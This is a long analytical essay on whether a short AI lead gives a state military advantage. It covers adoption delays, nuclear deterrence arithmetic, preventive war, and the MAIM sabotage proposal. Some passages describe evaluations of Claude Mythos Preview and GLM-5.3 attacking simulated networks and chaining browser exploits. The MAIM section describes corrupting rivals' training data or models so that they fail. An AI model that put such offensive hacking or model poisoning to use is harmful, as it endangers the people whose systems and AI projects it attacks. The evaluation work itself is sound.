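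Money is less of an obstacle once a model exists. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but running the finished model takes much less, so a military can copy software more easily than it can buy an aircraft carrier. This is partly why Horowitz thought commercial AI might narrow the gaps between armed forces.

Ding and Dafoe argue that an army with one AI system has not adopted AI in any useful sense, just as an army that buys one dynamo has not electrified. They expect the advantage to go to forces that can draw on a large civilian industry, because civilians develop a general-purpose technology much further than soldiers do. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian in a similar job earned about $100.

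Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify by training scientists, paying for research and subsidising industry. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its critical components. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, which the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt, and took 100,000 prisoners.

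Russia's general backwardness might explain all of this, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, even though its shipbuilding industry was weak too. The check is clever, but the evidence is thin. Part of the evidence is that one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic while the British sank 15, and such small numbers could easily reflect luck or where the boats patrolled.

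Applied to AI, this argument does not obviously favour the United States or China, because both have large AI industries that their armed forces can draw on. But it suggests that both will widen their lead over countries without such an industry, even if those countries can download the same models.

### From a model to economic output

A firm first needs access to a model, which is now quick to get. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The firm then has to connect the model to its own records and software and decide who checks the results. This can take an afternoon for a tool that drafts letters or years for one that approves loans, so a single estimate of the time would not be very useful.

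Reorganising the work takes longer. Suppose an engineering project takes 24 months, including three for design. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the project still takes more than 21 months. To gain more, the firm has to change how it tests and builds, perhaps by trying many more designs in simulation and building fewer prototypes. It may also need new machines and staff who can use them.

Electricity and computers were slow to raise productivity because firms first had to change their methods and train their staff. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, though the gains did appear there later.

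Ding and Dafoe expect a similar delay with AI. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the delay could last until around the 2050s. This estimate extrapolates far from a single precedent. Every factory needed new wiring and motors to use electricity, whereas offices can use AI through the computers and networks they already have. The 2050s therefore seem late for office work but more plausible for factories, which need new machinery before AI can do much of their physical work.

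### From a model to a fielded force

Armed forces go through similar steps under harder conditions. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that troops trust. Most military AI programmes stall at that stage, he said, because they need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to old equipment not designed for AI.

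Testing military AI is harder than testing commercial AI because an enemy will try to deceive the system. The enemy will also cut the system's communications, and most military AI needs a network connection to work. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, so the military cannot build them into weapons or into equipment that troops carry. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA to develop AI that works when communications are poor, but the project is still at an early stage.

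Procurement can take so long that technology changes before the equipment enters service. In the undersea sensing scenario from Pruet and colleagues, the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines could be out of date before its first deployment. By then, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life.

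A force also needs doctrine, or agreed ways of fighting with the new equipment, and people trained to apply it. Horowitz expects that AI that helps manage battles will require new military specialties and changes in recruitment and promotion. People with power under the old system may resist these changes. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

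The table gives some durations from Horowitz and from Ding and Dafoe. These durations have different start and end points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Technology | Period measured | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American industry | From the dynamo and light bulb to take-off | About 40 |
| Aircraft carriers in the Chinese navy | From first efforts to early competence | About 20 |
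| Radio in the US Navy | From first opportunity to full integration | 15 |
| Submarines | From the first modern submarine to large fleets in all leading navies | 13 |

All four took more than a decade, including the submarine, which had a narrow purpose and needed few changes elsewhere. But these are major changes in how a country works or fights, and a better program for sorting drone video is a much smaller one.

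### American and Chinese adoption in 2026

The two governments are pursuing different strategies, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The United States is concentrating on the best models and chips, believing they will bring a lasting strategic advantage. China also has competitive models but puts more effort into spreading cheap, good-enough AI through its economy, building it into physical systems, and exporting it to developing countries. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If Ding is right, China's strategy is the better one.

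American adoption of AI is lower than the country's lead in models would suggest. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 ranks the United States 24th in the world, with 28 percent adoption, according to The Cipher Brief. Singapore has 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates 54 percent. These figures cover the civilian economy and are a poor measure of how much work AI does. A country where half the people ask a chatbot for recipes could outrank one where a few large firms have rebuilt their operations around AI.

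The blogger abundanist's *The AGI Windfall Mirage* gives the targets of China's AI+ programme as 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These figures are not directly comparable with the American 28 percent, because they are goals and may count different things. Officials who have to meet a target also have a reason to count adoption loosely. The programme shows that Beijing treats adoption as a national aim, but it is weak evidence that Chinese firms already use AI more productively than American ones.

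Military adoption is harder to compare. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy which said that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not reflect the strategy. It also claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its armed forces "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a law first.

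Anthropic put advanced models on classified US government networks, and the Pentagon formalised the arrangement with a $200 million contract in July 2025. The arrangement broke down after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. A state can therefore be home to the world's best models and still cut its own forces off from some of them.

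China's government has more power over its companies, which should make such a dispute less likely. China's armed forces already use DeepSeek's models in military healthcare, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. But official pressure does not guarantee that armed forces will use a technology well, as the Russian army's attempt to electrify shows. Ding and Dafoe also think that the Chinese military pays too much attention to "trump card" weapons for defeating American forces. They expect AI to matter more in communications, logistics and intelligence, much as electricity did. In the 1890s people predicted electric rays of destruction, but armed forces got searchlights, telephones and radio instead.

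### When a lead is long enough to use

The Cipher Brief calls a model lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" to armed forces, because they need years to absorb AI. Slow absorption alone does not remove the lead, since the leader still finishes six months earlier if both sides take five years. But the lead is worth little, because for most of that time both sides have absorbed nearly the same amount.

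Suppose each side puts a new AI capability to use at a steady rate over A months, and the rival starts L months after the leader. If L is shorter than A, the largest gap between them, as a share of full use, is

L / A.

If L is longer than A, the leader has the capability in full use for L − A months before the rival begins. The table shows this for a six-month lead.

| Time to absorb the capability | Largest gap in use | How long the largest gap lasts |
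|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 5 months |
| 3 months | 100% | 3 months |
| 1 year | 50% | 6 months |
| 5 years | 10% | 4.5 years |
| 15 years | 3% | 14.5 years |

An AI lead shorter than the time needed to adopt the technology gives only a small advantage, although that advantage can last for years. If full use of AI would raise output by 20 percent and took five years, a six-month lead would put the leader's output at most 2 percentage points ahead. This assumes both states adopt AI at the same speed. A rival that adopts it faster could still finish first.

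AI could change this by shortening A, since it can write the software that connects old systems, generate tests and help train staff. If it cut A from five years to one, the largest gap would rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. But AI can't promote officers or decide who is to blame when a weapon hits the wrong target, and it would do little to speed up a shipyard. Once those steps take up most of the remaining time, a better model hardly shortens A further.

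Anthropic has claimed that armed forces can field new AI capabilities in weeks. It sells models to governments, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is probably right for some uses. A unit that looks for flaws in a rival's software needs few people and works on computers it already has. If it also has secure access to the developer's models, it can start using a new one almost at once. JPMorganChase similarly argues that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find such flaws could widen the gap between states "overnight". Analysts who already use AI on drone video or intercepted messages could also switch to a better model quickly, after some testing.

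Adopting new weapons and new ways of fighting is more likely to take years. Horowitz describes swarms of cheap drones that would have to adapt as the enemy shot some of them down, while coordinating with satellites and crewed aircraft. A force would have to buy the drones, learn to command them and perhaps give up some of its most prestigious aircraft. AGI would not remove these constraints. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that AGI will make smarter and faster decisions than people do, but argues that political and military realities limit the value of better or faster decisions. For example, a commander would still have to wait for ships to arrive, however good the plan and however quickly AGI produced it.

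The same AI technology can be quicker to field for one force than for another. Ukraine's forces already use AI in autonomous drone operations and adapt it as the battle changes. An American security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief says the United States is still learning to do this. Because Ukraine has the drones, trained operators and fresh data from the front, it may be able to field a better model with little more than a software update. A peacetime force that wants the same capability has to get the drones first.

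## What a lead is worth in war when both sides have nuclear weapons

In war, an AI lead of a few months helps most with work that needs only new software, such as finding flaws in computer systems, analysing intelligence, planning, or controlling drones that a force already has. Interceptor missiles, submarines and undersea sensors take years to build, so a rival can catch up in AI before the new hardware enters service.

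In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon suspects that AI's most important military effect may come through industry. He suggests that the largest gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. He thinks a country's ability to do this depends more on how well its society and government work than on the AI.

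### Claude Mythos Preview as a short cyber lead

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, is the clearest example so far of a short lead in a military skill. Before the launch, UK AISI gave an early version access to simulated networks and told it to attack them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

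The early version failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. In both rounds, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests show that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks. They provide little evidence of how it would perform against a military network in wartime, which would have people watching for intruders.

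Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave access to its launch partners and says it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which does much of America's electronic spying, was using the model. Two days later, Axios reported that the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers did not have access.

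Another American company, OpenAI, caught up on some tests within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, judging by the date in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The model finished the company network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's partners received a newer, stronger version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that this version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

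A Chinese company took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic then tested the model on flaws in the Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. One close result does not show that the models are equal at everything, and Epoch estimates a longer overall Chinese lag in cyber of six to seven months.

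Once the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, anyone could use them. Anthropic's researchers had a smaller version of the model combine two known Chrome flaws into one attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but it is hard to see how any state could keep such an ability to itself for long.

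### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's partners used the head start to search their own software for flaws. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave them access. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

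Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14 percent). Some maintainers asked it to slow its reports. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier finds the low number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. After five months, security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Anthropic's public record of the flaws, but it still considers AI very useful for finding such flaws.

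It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch thinks the model's clearer advantage was in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saved people time.

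Using a short cyber lead for defence can have effects that outlast the lead, because a browser flaw that Mozilla has fixed stays fixed when a rival gets an equally good model. The rival benefits too if it uses the same browser. An attacker who keeps a flaw secret would have to use it before anyone fixed it, either by striking at once or by breaking in and leaving a hidden way back. A government that broke in before a war would also risk discovery.

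### Why superiority in other weapons is not enough

A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces could survive an attack and still retaliate. Fearon explains why this matters with an argument by the economist Thomas Schelling. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state normally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. So an opponent with better AI, more drones and a larger economy still cannot safely invade it.

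Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. It has kept its nuclear forces despite American superiority in nearly every kind of weapon, and they make it fairly safe from invasion. For the same reason, Fearon doubts that rapid growth from AI would let one nuclear power conquer another.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may bid higher if it cares more about the outcome.

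Conventional and cyber superiority still matter when the stakes are too small for the loser to risk nuclear war. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Indian forces drove Pakistani troops from mountain positions at Kargil without crossing the line that divides Kashmir. In a war over Taiwan, AI that improved missile targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early on. The United States would then have to decide whether to accept the loss or escalate, which is the position China would want it to be in. But the stakes for both countries might be high enough to make nuclear use a real danger.

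Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in conventional war once both sides have it, since attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. He makes an exception for the period when only one side has the AI. If that side could find every intrusion into its own networks while shutting down the other's communications, its attacks might succeed before the other side adapted. He does not know whether this is realistic. Otherwise, he thinks the fear of hidden intrusions should make both sides less confident that a complicated attack would work.

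### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy almost every warhead at once. Suppose the target has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance that none does is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or about 2 percent. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.65 percent per warhead. For a 90 percent chance it would need 99.95 percent.

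The target can also build more warheads. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. Against 600, the same attack would leave 12 on average, and the chance of destroying all 600 would be about one in 180,000.

These results assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but one failure can affect many warheads. The table shows how much this matters by comparing cases in which the average number of surviving warheads is always four.

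| Situation | Chance of no retaliation |
|---|---|
| 200 independent warheads | 2% |
| 10 submarines with 20 warheads each | 82% |
| One tracking system, with a 10% chance that decoys fool it | 74% |
| 200 independent warheads, with a 30% chance that the command system fails | 31% |

If all the warheads are on ten submarines, the attacker has to succeed only ten times, with a 98 percent chance of success each time. The target's security depends on how many separate things the attacker must find, so a large arsenal kept in a few places may be less secure than a small one spread across many.

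The third case assumes that the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each warhead if its tracking works and about an 81 percent chance if decoys fool it. The average is again 98 percent. The attacker now has a good chance of destroying every warhead, but if the decoys work, about 38 survive. With the submarines, a failed attack leaves at least 20.

In the last case, the surviving warheads are useless if nobody can order their launch. If q is the probability that the command system fails, the chance of no retaliation is

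q + (1 − q) × 0.018.

A 30 percent chance of disabling the command system therefore helps the attacker far more than small improvements in accuracy, but the system has to stay disabled. If the target restored communications after a day, it could still retaliate with its surviving warheads unless the attacker had found and destroyed them by then.

No attacker would know these probabilities. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not estimate them reliably, because a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. A simulation could help, but its results would depend on assumptions about the enemy's equipment and how its crews would behave. A leader who was told that the chance of success was 90 percent might have no good way to know whether it was really 50.

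### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

AI could make submarines easier to find by picking out faint signals from many sensors. It could also search satellite images for missile launchers that move by road. An attacker would still have to build the sensors and weapons, and then strike all the targets at nearly the same time.

By a rough calculation, using AI to analyse images faster could more than halve the number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher, but that would still be too many for each launcher. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen. If a warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering the whole circle takes about (20/3)², or 44 warheads. If people spent ten of those minutes studying the images and AI cut that to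 almost nothing, the attacker would need about 20. To do better, the attacker would need constant surveillance and missiles that could change course in flight. A launcher limited to a few roads would be easier to hit.

Decoys can undo much of this gain. With nine convincing decoys for each real launcher, the attacker has ten times as many targets unless it can tell them apart. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that states could protect their missile submarines by putting them in large lakes if submarines became easy to find in the oceans. The United States could use Lake Superior, Russia could use Lake Baikal and China could use Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine ships couldn't reach them.

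Fearon draws on work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and an AI might find good approximate answers to most of the others. That would be enough for many military purposes, but it is less reassuring to an attacker who has to find every submarine, especially when the defender can deliberately make the problem harder.

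### Missile defence

AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, and automated factories could make interceptors cheaper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to overturn deterrence, imagines thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders said they had stopped 99 percent of roughly 300 missiles and drones. But if each had carried a nuclear warhead, the 1 percent that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

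Missile defence helps an attacker more than it helps a state that waits for the enemy to strike. A system that stops 90 percent of warheads would let through 20 of 200. If the state struck first with the 98 percent success rate used above, four enemy warheads would survive on average, and the defence would raise the chance that none got through from 2 percent to 67 percent. A rival may therefore see even an imperfect defence as preparation for a first strike.

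Fearon describes several ways the rival could respond. It could build more missiles and decoys, or missiles that change direction in flight. It could also avoid missile defences by sending weapons under the sea or smuggling them into its enemy's country. American missile defences appear to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. These responses would preserve deterrence, but weapons hidden near an enemy's ports would give both sides more to worry about in a crisis.

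### Attacks on command and control

A short lead in AI could matter soonest in an attack on nuclear command systems, because such an attack depends mostly on software and one success could affect every weapon. Mythos Preview makes this danger easier to imagine, but it began its tests already inside the networks it attacked, and states keep much of their nuclear equipment physically separate from outside networks.

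Fearon recommends making that separation much stricter. For messages that have to travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed code tables at both ends. States also have older precautions, such as the sealed letters in which each British prime minister tells the commanders of missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are kept in safes on the submarines, where a remote hacker could not change them.

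Some precautions are dangerous. A state that feared losing contact with its forces could let more officers launch without permission, or program missiles to need no further instructions. This would make a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental launch more likely. Even a modest improvement in an enemy's AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war if it led governments to loosen control of their weapons.

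### Whether superintelligence would overturn deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would give the leading state complete military dominance. He expects better sensors and missile defence, as well as millions of mouse-sized drones that could enter a country unnoticed and sabotage its nuclear forces. He adds that AI might invent new methods, such as a way to disable every warhead from a distance.

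He supports the claim with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year technological lead. The coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, it lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner forecasts about ten years of military progress in each calendar year. At that pace, a state would need a lead of two or three years to match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A six-month lead would be worth only five years of progress, assuming the leader could build the new weapons immediately. The most important difference, however, is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Iraq had been able to destroy several American cities, the coalition might not have attacked.

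He also suggests that a lead of months could be enough if the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking. This is the strongest version of his case, because it avoids most of the delay of building weapons. The hacking would have to work against equipment isolated from outside networks, work everywhere at once, and last until the attacker has captured or destroyed the rival's weapons.

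Fearon objects that if superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody can have a useful discussion about it. People can answer every proposed countermeasure by imagining a more powerful AI, until the AI is controlling the minds of the officers who guard the weapons. He prefers to start from what it could not do, such as predict a general's coin toss, know about every faulty part in its own side's missiles, or obtain information that no sensor had collected.

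Fearon seems right about the next several years. His case is weaker in a very fast takeoff, because the countermeasures he relies on take time. Digging tunnels, replacing communications and building new kinds of missile could take a decade, and the target might not know which weakness to fix. He also assumes that its nuclear forces are already well prepared and that its government keeps adapting them. If the leader's factories also became much faster, a rival that had previously kept up could fall behind.

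Much therefore depends on whether the leading state could build and deploy its new weapons before the target noticed and responded. Deterrence also depends on what governments believe. As Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, they will act on their expectations about AI whether or not those are accurate. A state might attack because it wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent.

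### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Aschenbrenner compares the dominance he expects from superintelligence to the start of the atomic era. But the monopoly did not give the United States dominance over the Soviet Union.

During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States answered the blockade with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain, though not the modified version that could carry atomic bombs.

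One reason for this restraint is that the United States had few bombs, about a dozen in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. Soviet troops could also have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. By the time the American stockpile was large, the monopoly was over or nearly so. American leaders also had moral and political reasons not to start another war. In 1950, when the United States had roughly 300 bombs, China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army against American forces in Korea and fought them to a stalemate.

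The American nuclear monopoly may still have been valuable, since it probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about Western Europe, though nobody can know what they would have done without it. A defender of Aschenbrenner could argue that the leader in AI would not spend most of its lead waiting for weapons, because superintelligence would design and run the factories. That is possible, but it requires industry to change much faster than it would from a lead in models alone.

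### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns, while most of them had four. It made every older battleship look obsolete. Germany's first ship of the type entered service almost three years later, in October 1909.

Britain got little from this head start. It had no war in which to use it, and Dreadnought reduced the value of Britain's own large fleet of older battleships more than it hurt anyone else. Germany could now compete in a new kind of ship, where Britain was only a few years ahead. But waiting would not have prevented this, since the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships.

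When war began in 1914, Britain had about three of the new capital ships for every two German ones, mainly because it had the shipyards and was willing to pay for more ships. Its three-year lead had mattered much less, because Germany had by then long known how to build dreadnoughts too.

An AI lead could hurt the leading military power. If AI made cheap drones good enough to sink aircraft carriers, the United States would have more to lose than China, because it has 11 large carriers and China has three. The advantage could then pass to whichever country made drones faster, even if the other had better software.

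## How rivals act before a lead takes effect

A state that expects a rival's AI to weaken it has a reason to act while it is still strong. It might speed up its own work, copy the rival's methods, sabotage the rival's data centres or even go to war. An AI lead can therefore cause a crisis even if the lead would otherwise have faded without much effect.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon, who doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two states might fight even though both would do better to settle. Because war is costly, some peaceful division of whatever they are disputing should leave both better off. But a state that is growing stronger will be able to demand a larger share later, and if it promises not to, nobody can enforce that promise once it is strong. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extends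 the argument to other causes of war and finds that large, rapid shifts in power often underlie them.

Suppose two states are disputing something worth 1. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but expects only a 0.3 chance later. If it attacks now, it gets 0.5 minus its own costs of war. If it waits, it can settle later. In the simplest case, it then receives the whole gain from settling peacefully, which equals both sides' costs of war. That gives it 0.3, minus its own costs, plus the combined costs. Its own costs cancel out, so attacking pays only if

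fall in its chance of winning > combined costs of war.

The fall here is 0.2, so the declining state does better by attacking if the combined costs are 0.15 and by waiting if they are 0.4. If the two sides split these costs equally, it gets 0.425 from attacking and 0.375 from waiting in the first case, and 0.3 from attacking and 0.5 from waiting in the second.

This case favors peace more than is realistic, because a stronger rival is unlikely to let the declining state have the whole gain. If they split it equally, the declining state does better by attacking when the fall is more than half the combined costs. With combined costs of 0.4, it would be indifferent between war and peace at a fall of 0.2. If the rising state keeps the whole gain, any fall makes attacking the better choice, unless the rising state offers something in return today.

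Nuclear retaliation could do a state more harm than losing the whole dispute, in which case no expected fall in its chance of winning a later war would justify attacking now. Sabotage is easier to justify. If hacking a rival's data centre does little harm to either side and does not lead to war, even a small expected shift in power could be reason enough to do it. A follower that expects to match the leader's AI within months, before the leader has used it much, has less reason to attack or sabotage the leader.

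Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do now that would constrain it once it was dominant. He suggests one possibility, building American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create AI without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a constraint. China would also have to trust that the United States was not secretly training another model without the safeguard.

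### When leads are hard to observe

Two states can also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI makes this more likely. Unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computers.

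Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The leader thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war over it, and the follower thinks its own chance is 0.5. If the combined costs of war are 0.15, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 1.05, so no division can satisfy both. If the combined costs are 0.4, those shares add up to 0.8, which leaves room for a deal.

Beliefs about AGI matter in a similar way. If the leader thinks its AI is just a useful tool, it will see no reason to reassure a follower that expects the same AI to cut its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. The follower might then attack to prevent a shift in power that the leader does not expect.

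Uncertainty can also hold a follower back. If it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that AI will have this effect, and otherwise expects no change, the expected fall is about 0.07, which is too little to justify a war with combined costs of 0.15. The follower would have to be more than 75 percent sure of the effect for war to be justified. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on preventive attacks, also finds that uncertainty about AGI could either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered responses that might cause a crisis depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first.

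In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, unclear period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She thinks a faster race could be safer if each side could see roughly how far the other had got. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps is probably right that openness would prevent some wars that begin with a misjudgement. But openness does nothing to solve the commitment problem, because a follower that can see its rival is about to pull far ahead has more reason to attack.

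For now, a preventive war over AI seems unlikely. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical, that an attack might not stop a rival's programme, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

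### The follower's other options

A rival's most obvious response is to race. Spending more on chips and research can shorten the lead, but it may also alarm the leader into spending more.

Copying costs less than sabotage and gives the leader less reason for alarm. Delaney suggests that China may not bother with sabotage if it expects to follow closely behind, although its shortage of chips could still hold it back. American export controls and measures against distillation are meant to lengthen the lead, but if they work, China will expect to lose more power and so have more reason for sabotage.

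A follower can also look for allies, who may have chips, engineers or customers that it lacks. But an alliance takes time to organise, and its members may prefer to buy the leader's AI. As a partner for China, Russia might be more dangerous than useful. Delaney points out that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing.

The remaining option is to bargain. The follower could offer to slow its own work if the leader accepts limits too or shares its technology. The follower has the most to offer while it is still close behind. But a promise of access is worth little if the leader can withdraw it later, so the follower should prefer safer terms, such as chips delivered now or inspections that would reveal a broken promise early.

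### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal for preventing one state from dominating through AI relies on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals disable the project. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Rivals would have reason to act whether or not they expected the state to control the superintelligence, because a state that controlled it could dominate them and one that lost control could endanger everyone.

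Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a rival could escalate its attacks on an AI project. The rival would begin by spying. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or the model itself, so that the project produced a disappointing model and nobody knew why. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next. Missiles could destroy the data centres, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. Moving the data centres underground would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

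"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters states from bidding for superintelligence, but that this deterrence needs to be maintained. It recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals can tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. It also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

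Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks an attacker may not need to destroy every target, because a few large sites hold much of the computing power. China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the American armed forces might no longer trust it.

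Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. The leader could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Delaney replies that a threat can work without a clear limit. Russia does not know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is more cautious as a result. The comparison works for small acts of sabotage, but less well for missile strikes on American soil, which would be a far bigger step than shooting down a drone.

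Mazarr's most serious objection to MAIM is that it requires both sides to be ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence kept the Cold War peaceful because neither side could gain by doing so. Under MAIM, states would also have to decide whether to strike based on uncertain intelligence about a rival's software. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might also be able to block the attack.

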